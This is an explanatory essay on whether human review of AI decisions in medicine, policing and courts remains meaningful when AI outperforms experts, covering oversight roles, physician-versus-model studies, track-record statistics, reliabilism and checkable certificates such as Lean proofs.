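# Whether Human Oversight of AI Decisions Stays Meaningful When Machines Outperform Experts

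## The argument that people cannot check what they cannot master

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that at least one person supervises an AI system and can change or stop what follows from its outputs. Hospitals, courts, police forces and armies use AI systems for decisions that affect people's health, liberty and lives, and the usual safeguard is to have someone review the output before anyone acts on it. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve what an AI system produces (BMJ Future Health, 2026). The safeguard works only if the reviewer can tell a good output from a bad one, which is doubtful when the system is right more often than the reviewer and has drawn on more data than anyone could examine in a lifetime.

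The *overseer* is the person whose job is to check an AI system's conclusions and who can change or stop what follows from them. The *final arbiter* is the person or system whose judgment prevails when human and machine disagree. Often one person is both, but a hospital could let a junior doctor object to a machine's reading and leave the decision to a senior colleague. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes disagreements between clinicians and AI as a particularly difficult part of working with these systems.

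### One scan, two readers

A patient comes into an emergency department with a sudden, severe headache, and someone has to decide from a CT scan, a stack of X-ray cross-sections of the head, whether there is bleeding inside the skull. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this task as a worked example. An AI tool highlights suspect regions of the scan and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician then reviews the flags, reads the images and decides what to do. A missed bleed can delay treatment, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary intervention.

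Suppose that the developers trained the tool on two million head scans, and that the radiologist has read ten a day, 220 days a year, for twenty years. She has seen 44,000. At that pace she would need about nine hundred years to see everything that went into the tool. (The figures are an illustration and describe no actual product.)

The tool works by pattern recognition. Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote, so anyone can trace the code to see why it gave a certain output. Nobody has written rules that identify a bleed in every skull, so developers use machine learning. They collect scans already labeled "bleed" or "no bleed" and feed each one to a model, a mathematical function with perhaps millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The model returns a probability that the scan shows a bleed. A formula called the loss function measures the gap between that probability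 and the label, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. After many repetitions, the weights capture image patterns that accompanied bleeding in the training scans.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, identify two consequences that also hold for medical tools. The first is that the output is an estimate with some rate of error. The second is that the weights do not correspond to rules or reasoning that a person could read, so nobody can trace how the model reached its output as they could with ordinary code. The radiologist also recognises patterns and may struggle to say exactly how, but she can point to a bright patch and say that it is blood, and a colleague can look at the same patch and disagree.

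### In, on and over the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from engineering, and people often use it for any arrangement that involves a human, but there are three distinct roles. A radiologist *in the loop* approves each decision by reading every scan and signing every report. *Clinical AI in Radiology*, a review, describes this as the most common form once a tool is in use, with radiologists editing the machine's output before it enters the patient's record. A radiologist *on the loop* watches as the tool sorts the scans and intervenes in exceptions, such as when the tool reports low confidence. Someone *over the loop* sets the rules, such as which patients the tool may handle and what probability should raise an alarm, and then reviews the results over weeks or months. With people on or over the loop, the tool can be an *autonomous system*, one whose conclusion takes effect without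 a person approving the individual case.

The terms for human oversight are not settled. *Implementation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Translation Into Health Care Practice*, a scoping review, lists human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as analogous terms. Gaube and colleagues instead divide oversight into layers. Real-time oversight corrects or halts single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks at many cases together, for example when a developer notices that a model's accuracy has drifted and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. People in and on the loop do real-time oversight, while people over the loop do most of the rest.

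Overseers can also have different goals, which Gaube and colleagues rank by difficulty. The easiest is handover, where a person takes charge because the system has failed or reached the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder because the overseer has to notice that an output is inadequate and decide whether to replace it. The hardest is what they call synergy, where the overseer intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, to the point where human and machine together do better than either would alone, a result also called *complementarity*.

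### What meaningful oversight requires

A doctor's signature under a report shows that a doctor was present. It does not show that she could have caught a mistake. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the assumption that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

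- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives no causal power, and neither does an objection that everyone ignores by default.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer has sufficient knowledge of the decision situation, which includes what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention.
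- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer actually wants to reduce the risk. Someone who cannot be bothered, or who uses overrides to discriminate, fails here even with everything else in place.

They hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for what happens, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. How much knowledge or power is enough depends on the setting, and they deliberately leave that open.

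A 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* gives a similar list. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen wrote it as part of a collaboration between Duke Health and Erasmus MC. According to the summary on Duke Health's page *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, their conditions are that clinicians know the system, have enough time to judge its output, have the authority to dispute its recommendations and can intervene in practice. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, calls these conditions epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

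The medical commentary lists time as a separate condition, whereas Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that damages epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power. The commentary also splits causal power into authority and practical ability, which makes sense in a hospital, where a junior doctor may have a working override button but no authority to press it. Only Sterz and colleagues include motive. For most purposes, one can combine the two lists and call oversight *meaningful* when the overseer has the knowledge, time, authority and practical ability to catch and correct errors.

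One common reason oversight fails is that institutions assign responsibility, the capacity to verify and authority separately. According to *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a study that used newborn hospital discharge as its test case, the three can be separated within one organisation. A clinician may then be responsible for a document that she had neither the time to check nor the power to change.

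A hospital can do much to repair this by allowing more minutes per scan, protecting staff who object, fixing the button and training people on known errors. But it may be unable to meet the knowledge condition. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight. If the machine's reading reflects two million scans and the radiologist's reflects 44,000, though, she might not have enough however much training or time she gets.

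### The argument in numbered steps

That worry can grow into a general argument against human checking. Laid out in full, it has four premises:

1. On the task in question, the machine is more accurate than the expert.
2. The machine's conclusion rests on more data than a person can master.
3. To verify a conclusion is to re-derive it from the evidence.
4. An overseer who cannot verify a conclusion adds nothing to the decision, or does harm.

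*Therefore* case-by-case oversight is empty, and experts will lose their place as final arbiters.

According to the middle premises, verifying a conclusion means re-deriving it, and nobody can re-derive a conclusion from data that nobody can master, so the overseer cannot verify it. Under premise 4, an overseer who cannot verify conclusions is useless or worse.

The machine's superior accuracy, in premise 1, explains where the harm would come from. Suppose that the machine reads 950 of 1,000 head scans correctly and the radiologist reads 900 correctly, and that the only question is whether there is a bleed. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The scans they both read correctly add equally to their totals, so the machine must be right in 50 more of the disagreements than the radiologist, however much their mistakes overlap. An *override* is a human decision that replaces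 the machine's recommendation in a particular case. If the radiologist overrides the machine every time they disagree, the hospital ends up with her 900 correct readings instead of the machine's 950, and 50 more patients in every thousand get a wrong reading.

That calculation applies to a radiologist who overrides the machine whenever they disagree. A radiologist who overrode it only occasionally could be more accurate than the machine if she could tell in which disagreements she was likely to be right. Premise 4 rules this out, because under it someone who cannot verify the machine's conclusion cannot tell this either.

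Premise 2 is ambiguous, because "more data than a person can master" can describe either the data a system was trained on or the evidence about a single case. With the head scan, it describes the training data. The evidence about this patient is a stack of images that the radiologist can also see. A system that recommends a military target may instead combine thousands of separate pieces of information about one person or place, in which case the overseer, unlike the radiologist, cannot read all the evidence.

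The conclusion has gaps of its own. Case-by-case oversight is the work of people in the loop and, partly, on it. Nothing in the four premises concerns people over the loop, who judge a system by its results across many cases. And the step from "oversight is empty" to "experts will lose their place as final arbiters" needs a further premise:

5. Accuracy is all that a final arbiter is for.

Without it, someone could accept the first four premises and still want a human to have the last word, for example because a patient deserves an answer from a person or because somebody has to be accountable.

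### Who has argued for which part

The argument draws on writers with quite different aims, several of whom would reject it as a whole. David Weinberger (2017) supplied the philosophical background in *Alien knowledge*, a blog post that introduces a longer essay. He observed that machine learning was proving more accurate than people in some situations, in ways that people cannot follow, and he thought this was transforming knowledge. His later work moved from observation towards advice. Berkman Klein Center's *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding*, a summary of an excerpt from his 2019 book *Everyday Chaos*, states that using the new tools means giving up the insistence on always understanding how things happen. Another of his essays, Aeon's *Our world is a black box*, adds that models are hard to follow because they generalise from their data statistically,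 in ways that a person cannot always understand.

So Weinberger holds premise 1 for some tasks, and something close to premise 2. His point is more about how machines get their results than about how much data they use. The two are separate, since a person can fail to follow a model built on very little data and can understand a simple average of a billion numbers. Giving up on understanding a result also doesn't require giving up on checking it.

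Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and formerly led safety audits of AI-powered systems. She says that when a model draws on thousands of data points, a human could not really sift through them all to find out whether the output was wrong, and that the problem grows as systems use more data. She concludes that a human in the loop is "not always a meaningful mitigation". Her argument relies on premise 2 and, without stating it, on premise 3, since she takes checking to mean going back through the data.

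But Khlaaf does not accept premise 1. Writing about military targeting, she calls generative AI a flawed technology that fabricates outputs and is often only about 50% accurate. She worries that people cannot check a machine that badly needs checking, which is not a reason to hand it the decision. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), treats the same difficulty as a reason to limit the machines. It calls for a moratorium until, among other things, every system in military operations stays within its users' cognitive capacities. People's inability to master the data is therefore compatible with either handing decisions to machines or limiting them, and which policy looks sensible depends heavily on whether the machine is in fact more accurate.

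The clearest statement of premise 3 comes from policing. Relins and Birks discuss general-purpose AI, meaning systems built on large language models that will attempt any task a user can describe in words. Police forces are considering such systems for summarising intelligence and drafting reports. An officer given a machine-written summary of a 400-page case file cannot discover that it omits the one witness who contradicts the others unless she knows what the file contains. If she already knows, she does not need the summary, and if she does not, she has to read the file to check the summary properly, which is the work the system was meant to save. Relins and Birks conclude that for many such tasks human-in-the-loop review is "conceptually incoherent", because it is supposed to provide both the savings of automation and the safety of human judgment on the same piece of work.

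Relins and Birks do not extend the dilemma to narrow AI, which is built for one defined task and tested to a known accuracy, because they think oversight is workable there. The tool gives a score or a classification, and the human weighs it against the tool's known strengths and weaknesses and against facts the tool never had. Nobody asks her to check its workings. A head-scan reader that outputs a probability of haemorrhage is narrow AI, so Relins and Birks, who state the dilemma most sharply, would not apply it to the case that seems to illustrate it best. They also deny that anyone can measure the accuracy of general-purpose systems on open-ended writing, so where they accept premise 3, they do not rely on premise 1. They recommend a pause on deploying general-purpose systems in policing until there is evidence on the systems' behaviour.

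Doubts about what the overseer contributes (premise 4) have several sources. Sterz and colleagues report an irony that earlier critics had noticed: developers build many AI systems to outperform human experts, and institutions then appoint those same experts to supervise them. They say this is typical in some areas of medical diagnostics. They also cite cases in which human operators caught automated systems' errors, and they call the research as a whole mixed. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) describe human-in-the-loop oversight in health care as closer to "symbolic reassurance" than to protection. They argue, for reasons that have little to do with machines outperforming experts, that AI can amplify existing inequities on a very large scale, that a single supposedly neutral reviewer will miss harms to people in overlapping disadvantaged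 groups, and that clinicians work under constraints that rule out seriously questioning an output.

One can accept much of this and conclude only that the checking should happen elsewhere. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) discusses an article by the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II, who thinks current arrangements rely too much on individual clinicians reviewing each recommendation and urges policymakers to reduce that role. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA* by Emanuel and co-authors comes closest to the full argument. They hold that keeping humans in the loop may ultimately worsen clinical performance, as EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports.

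### Empirical, conceptual and moral premises

The premises are of different kinds, so no single sort of evidence could settle the argument. Premise 3, that verifying is re-deriving, is a conceptual claim about what should count as verification, so no experiment could establish it. Philosophers of medicine disagree about a related question, which is what gives anyone a right to rely on a medical conclusion. According to *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making*, London holds that reliable performance, validated under different conditions, can sometimes matter more than a transparent process, and Durán and Jongsma hold that an opaque system can still count as reliable to an extent if people have tested and overseen it adequately. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, ask what medical AI can claim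 to "know". They tie a doctor's authority to the scientific method behind medical practice, and argue that medical AI uses a different method.

Premise 5, that an arbiter's only purpose is to be accurate, is a moral claim. It concerns what people owe to someone whose liberty or treatment is at stake, and a person could reject it while accepting every measurement of accuracy.

The other premises are mainly empirical. Whether a conclusion rests on more data than a person can master is a fact about a given system, once it is clear whether "data" means the training set or the evidence in the case. Researchers can compare decisions made with and without overseers who cannot re-derive a conclusion, to test whether such overseers add nothing or do harm. The claim that experts *will* lose their place is a forecast about hospitals, courts and armies, which could keep or dismiss arbiters regardless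 of how much they add. Premise 1 is also empirical. It can only be about a particular system beating particular experts at a particular task, and to know that, someone must have scored both against the right answer.

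## How anyone can know that the machine is more accurate

Psychologists were comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas long before machine learning. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether predictions about people were more accurate when a professional weighed the facts by judgment or when a formula added them up with fixed weights. He found sixteen to twenty usable comparisons, depending on how strictly one counts, on questions such as who would finish a training course, break parole or recover from psychosis. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professional or better.

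In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of formulas. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the professionals in 6% to 16%. Experience did not help the professionals, and they did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview.

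One likely reason a formula can be more accurate than an expert is that it always gives the same answer to the same facts, and people do not. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) fitted a simple formula to the judgments that each of 29 clinicians had made about psychiatric patients, and the formula was usually more accurate than the clinician it copied. None of this took much data, and anyone could work through such a formula on paper. Premise 1, that the machine is more accurate, can therefore be true even when premise 2, that it uses more data than anyone can master, is false.

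Doctors have done better in diagnosis. The few direct comparisons between doctors and bedside prediction rules, which turn a handful of symptoms and test results into a probability of disease, have rarely found the rule superior. Usually one side misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms, because doctor and rule have different thresholds for calling a patient ill. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The rule catches 95 of them and raises 300 false alarms, while the doctor catches 85 and raises 100. The doctor makes 115 mistakes and the rule makes 305, so the doctor is more accurate if all mistakes count equally. But the rule misses ten fewer sick patients while raising 200 more false alarms, so the hospital should prefer it if a miss does more than twenty times as much harm as a false alarm. So Premise 1 has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much each kind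 of mistake counts.

### Language models against physicians

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models from late 2024 with physicians. Its most realistic experiment used 76 patients from the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers took the text in each patient's record at three moments: arrival, examination by the emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. o1 and two senior internists each listed up to five possible diagnoses from that text alone. Two other physicians graded the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The percentages below are the share of lists that scored 4 or 5, meaning they contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

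| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The differences were statistically significant only at the first two moments. At admission, o1 beat the better physician by two patients out of 76. The blinding worked well, since one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The grading was less reliable, because the two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time.

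The other experiments used written cases and often compared the model's scores with physicians' scores from earlier studies. On five cases about how to treat a patient, o1-preview, an early version of the model, had a median score of 89%, against 34% for physicians with ordinary reference works. But the model did not list significantly more of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which are dangerous to overlook, than physicians did. On six cases that had never been released publicly, so that no model could have memorised them, it scored 97% against the physicians' 74%. With so few cases, however, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from just below zero to about 41 percentage points, so the model's advantage could be very large or nonexistent.

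The abstract nevertheless claims that the model outperformed physicians "in all experiments", which is stronger than these results allow. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), went further and claimed superhuman performance in every experiment. The published title drops the word "superhuman".

The emergency-room task was also narrower than emergency medicine. The physicians and the model had only text, whereas a doctor at the bedside can hear that a patient is in distress and look at the scan. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected that the physicians and the model were writing second-opinion lists of diagnoses, not making decisions in real time. Peter Brodeur himself warned,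 in remarks quoted by TechTarget, that a model might name the right diagnosis and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. The restriction to text may matter less with newer systems. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) found that a model using text, audio and images could stabilise the patients in four acute cases, though these cases were simulated.

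Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, tested a system that acts as well as diagnoses. Their agent, MIRA, questions patients, orders tests and prescribes drugs inside a simulated hospital record. As The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes, the team replayed more than 500 real emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of American hospital records. A second AI agent played the patient and answered only from the record. On 311 of the cases, MIRA reached the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time, four experienced specialists 78.1%, and a mixed group of specialists and junior doctors 71.1%. (Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the number of physicians in the panel at six.)

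According to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), MIRA and the physicians had the same tools, with more than 85,000 possible actions. But Wei Xing, a mathematician quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), noted that MIRA ordered roughly twice as many blood tests as the doctors, and that the extra information could itself explain its higher accuracy. He added that MIRA's lead came mostly from conditions with clear test results. It diagnosed appendicitis correctly in 98.6% of cases but pneumonia in only 72.4%, and its lead over the doctors was smallest for pneumonia and urinary infections, two of the most common reasons for an emergency visit. The team also could not rule out that the underlying models had been trained on MIMIC-IV, in which case the score is closer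 to an upper bound on MIRA's accuracy than to an estimate of it.

MIRA runs on GPT-4o and o1-preview, so both studies measured models that OpenAI has since replaced. Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do as well or better. That seems very likely for the written tasks, so the weak points in the comparison with physicians matter more than the exact scores.

### What counts as the right answer

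Each of these percentages measures agreement with a *reference standard*, the answer used to score both the machine and the expert. The best standards are outcomes, such as the biopsy result for a suspicious lump or, for a prognosis, whether the patient was alive five years later. A pathologist still has to interpret the biopsy, but she can examine the tissue itself, while the radiologist had only an image. Because neither the machine nor the radiologist supplied the answer, either can turn out to be more accurate.

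Often no such outcome exists, so studies use expert judgment as the standard. If a panel of radiologists labels 1,000 head scans and gets 50 of them wrong, a machine that reads every scan correctly will score 95%, because the study counts its 50 corrections of the panel as errors. A machine that has learned to copy the panel, including its mistakes, will score 100%. A study like this can show that a machine beats an individual radiologist, since panels are usually better than their members, but not that it beats the panel.

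The emergency-room study falls between these cases. According to the preprint by Brodeur and colleagues, two internists read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. They relied on judgment, but they had hindsight that neither o1 nor the competing physicians had, so comparison with their diagnosis could reveal a real advantage for either side. But the same two internists then graded the lists, so any blind spot they had affected both the final diagnosis and the grades.

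The study graded MIRA against the diagnosis documented in the dataset. That diagnosis probably rests on firm evidence for appendicitis, but for pneumonia it may be one doctor's judgment. The study could therefore have marked some of MIRA's correct pneumonia diagnoses as errors, and counted others as correct because MIRA made the same mistake as the doctor. The comparison physicians also worked in German emergency departments, so the study graded them against the diagnostic habits of American colleagues.

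A written guideline can also serve as the standard. In the same week, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Liévin et al., 2026) reported on Google's AMIE, a system that manages patients over several visits. According to The Decoder, reviewers rated AMIE's overall plan for the first visit appropriate in 95% of cases and the physicians' plans in 72%, with British clinical guidelines as the benchmark. A doctor who departs from the guideline for a good reason loses marks on such a test. Alfonso Valencia, a computational biologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, doubted that "orthodoxy" in following guidelines would always be an advantage with real patients, whose cases may call for flexibility.

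### Answers that never arrive

Even checking against outcomes leaves a gap, because the outcome may be known only for cases that experts selected. Doctors, for example, order biopsies only for patients who look suspicious. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and the clearest attempt to deal with it comes from research on the courts.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges decided whether each defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail, and under state law they were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk using data from released defendants, since only they had the chance to miss a court date. When the algorithm would release someone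 the judge detained, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court, and the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that was not in the data.

They get around this by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The court knows which of the lenient judges' 90 came back, because all of them were released. The algorithm picks the ten riskiest of those 90, and they are counted as jailed, which leaves 80 released, the same number as under the strict judges. If these 80 missed court less often than the strict judges' 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judges did. The comparison doesn't require guessing how detained defendants would have behaved.

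On this test, the algorithm chose better than the stricter judges. The study's bolder, best-known estimates are that the algorithm could cut crime (by which the researchers mainly meant missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Those figures come from a simulation that re-sorts all defendants, so they do depend on estimates for people judges had detained. They also assume that the algorithm's ranking determines who is jailed, whereas judges who receive risk scores often overrule them.

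The same gap can keep an overseer from ever learning how good her machine is. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a decision maker who supervises a machine through a long series of high-stakes choices, such as whether to perform a biopsy. She does what seems best for each patient and updates her opinion of the machine as results come in, but she finds out whether the machine was right only if she acts.

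Overruling the machine can keep a doctor from learning how accurate it is. Suppose a doctor thinks the machine is equally likely to be good, meaning that 90% of the biopsies it recommends find cancer, or poor, meaning that 60% do. If she performs a recommended biopsy and it finds cancer, Bayes' rule raises her confidence that the machine is good from 50% to 60%, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If she overrules the machine and performs no biopsy, her confidence stays at 50% whether or not the patient has cancer, so she may well overrule the machine again with the next patient.

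*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* identifies conditions under which the decision maker goes on regularly overruling the machine forever, yet never quite dismisses it. Under some conditions, she may also come to believe that the machine is better when it is not. ESMT Berlin's press release about the work, *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), stresses that persistent overruling therefore need not come from prejudice against machines. The more important consequence for premise 1 is that even an overseer's long experience can be a poor guide to whether she or the machine is more accurate. A hospital could fix much of this problem by following up a random sample of all patients, including those on whom nobody acted. A court could not easily do the same, because it would have to release defendants at random.

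### How long a clean record has to be

A *track record* is the measured accuracy of a system over many past cases whose true answers became known. When errors are rare but catastrophic, the record has to be far longer than people tend to expect. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, explained a shortcut for the case in which a system has made no errors at all. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

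$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 300 clean cases support the claim that the error rate is below 1%, and it takes 30,000 to support "below 1 in 10,000".

The Decoder reports that specialist reviewers found no dangerous drug interactions in MIRA's recommendations. But even if they had checked 500 cases, they could have ruled out only rates of dangerous interactions above about 0.6%. In an emergency department with 50,000 patients a year, that rate would mean 300 dangerous prescriptions.

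Rare diseases make a machine's accuracy even harder to measure. If one patient in 1,000 has a certain condition, the records of 30,000 patients will include about 30 who have it. Even if a machine detected all 30 cases, it could still miss nearly one in ten in the long run.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and that future cases will resemble past ones. But hospitals change their scanners, and patients differ from one hospital to another. Researchers call such a change *distribution shift*. It makes a machine's record weaker evidence of future accuracy, because the machine may have learned patterns that hold only where it trained. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, trained a model on X-rays from two American institutions and tested it at a third. The model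 gave a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 93% of the time on new X-rays from the original institutions, and about 82% of the time at the third. They also found that a network could tell which of the two original institutions an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Since about 34% of the X-rays at one showed pneumonia and about 1% at the other, a model could do well partly by recognising the hospital.

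A machine's track record can become misleading when the patient population changes, even if the machine reads images as well as before. For example, a tool might catch 90% of pneumonias and correctly clear 90% of healthy patients. If 34% of patients have pneumonia, 82% of the tool's alarms are right, but if 1% have it, only about 8% are.

Shifts are harder to define for language models because nobody outside the developer knows exactly what was in the training data. Midhun Parakkal Unni, who works on AI for health and is also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, said it is "not obvious" how such models behave in scenarios they have not seen, and he considers large-scale testing in real settings necessary. The evidence so far is narrow. MIMIC-IV comes from Beth Israel Deaconess, so the emergency-room results for o1 and MIRA are both based on patients from a single Boston hospital.

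A software update can also make a system's track record less relevant. When Google's researchers moved AMIE's specialised machinery from an older language model to a newer one, the advantage it had given almost vanished because the newer model was good enough without it. A hospital that had bought the machinery because of the first result would have been relying on a measurement that no longer applied.

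### Accepting a conclusion that nobody understands

Philosophers disagree about whether a system's long record on patients like these, scored against outcomes, justifies believing its next conclusion if nobody can follow how it got there. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) adapted this view to computers and called it computational reliabilism. They argue that nobody needs to trace the computation if there are good indicators that the process is reliable. The indicators they name are tests of the software against its specification and against data, checks that results hold when the assumptions change, the history of successes and failures, and the expert knowledge that went into the system.

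Medicine already works this way to some extent. Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades with good evidence that it worked but without knowing how. If that was reasonable, a conclusion can sometimes be verified without re-deriving it, which casts doubt on premise 3.

An old objection to reliabilism is weaker here than it first seems. In *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge*, Laurence BonJour (1980) imagined Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence of his gift. Norman suddenly comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, yet the belief seems irrational. A radiologist who has seen a tool's record is better placed than Norman because she has evidence that the tool is reliable.

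The generality problem, which Conee and Feldman (1998) pressed, is harder to answer. The process behind any conclusion can be described in many ways. For one head scan, it could be this tool reading a scan, or this tool reading a scan of an elderly patient, taken on a new scanner after earlier brain surgery. The tool may be right 95% of the time under the first description and 70% under the second, and reliabilism does not settle which figure should govern belief about this patient. In practice this is distribution shift again. Narrower descriptions fit the patient better but leave fewer past cases to count, and by the 3/n rule a handful of cases is very weak evidence of accuracy.

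Others accept reliabilism as a theory of belief but deny that it settles what to do. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue that decisions needing moral justification require human procedures around the machine as well as reliability. Durán and Jongsma (2021) largely agree. In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, they hold that reliability can justify a doctor in believing a result but is not enough to justify acting on it, since she still has to deliberate about what is desirable for the patient.

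When a tool's track record justifies believing its output, it justifies the same degree of belief in every case of the same kind. A radiologist who knows only that the tool is right on 95% of similar scans has good reason to accept its reading of this one. But she cannot tell from the record whether this scan is among the 5% it gets wrong. She needs information about the case itself, such as a further test.

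## Checking one conclusion without redoing the analysis

According to premise 3, the radiologist could verify this one reading only by redoing the machine's analysis. Factoring is a simple counterexample. To find two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051, a person could try dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2. The first 22 primes fail, and the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication.

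The gap between finding and checking widens quickly as the numbers grow. In 2020 a team of researchers factored RSA-250, a number with 250 digits, using as much computing as one processor core could do in about 2,700 years. A laptop can check their answer in well under a second, and the person running the check does not need to know what method they used. (Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard, but no one has published a fast method for ordinary computers.)

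So premise 3 is false as a general claim. Re-deriving a conclusion is not always enough to verify it, either, because a second analyst who repeats a flawed calculation on the same data will get the same wrong answer. An overseer needs a check that takes less work than the original analysis and does not share its mistakes. Bali warns that as AI systems surpass experts, the effort needed to verify their reasons may grow "beyond practical human limits", and proposes that the systems supply "verifiable artifacts" with their answers. Whether this is possible depends on the task.

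### Proofs that a computer can check

A *certificate* is something supplied with a conclusion so that checking it takes less work than finding it. The factors 83 and 97 are a certificate for the claim that 8,051 is not prime. Mathematicians can now supply certificates for much harder claims by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

The author first writes the theorem as a formal statement, in which every term has an exact definition, and then writes the proof as Lean code. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The keyword "sorry" makes Lean accept a claim without proof, so a checker must also confirm that the finished proof contains no "sorry" and no extra axioms. If the proof passes, the checker knows that the formal statement is true, even if she cannot follow any of the argument.

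Checking a conclusion without redoing the analysis can save a great deal of reading. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results in a 249-page document. Each came with a formal proof in Lean that a machine can re-check, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a blog post by the company noze. Anyone who only wants to know what Lean established can read the formal statements and skip the arguments.

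Two months later, on 6 October, OpenAI published a much larger set of 722 manuscripts, which came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. But only about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). The rest were in prose, and OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

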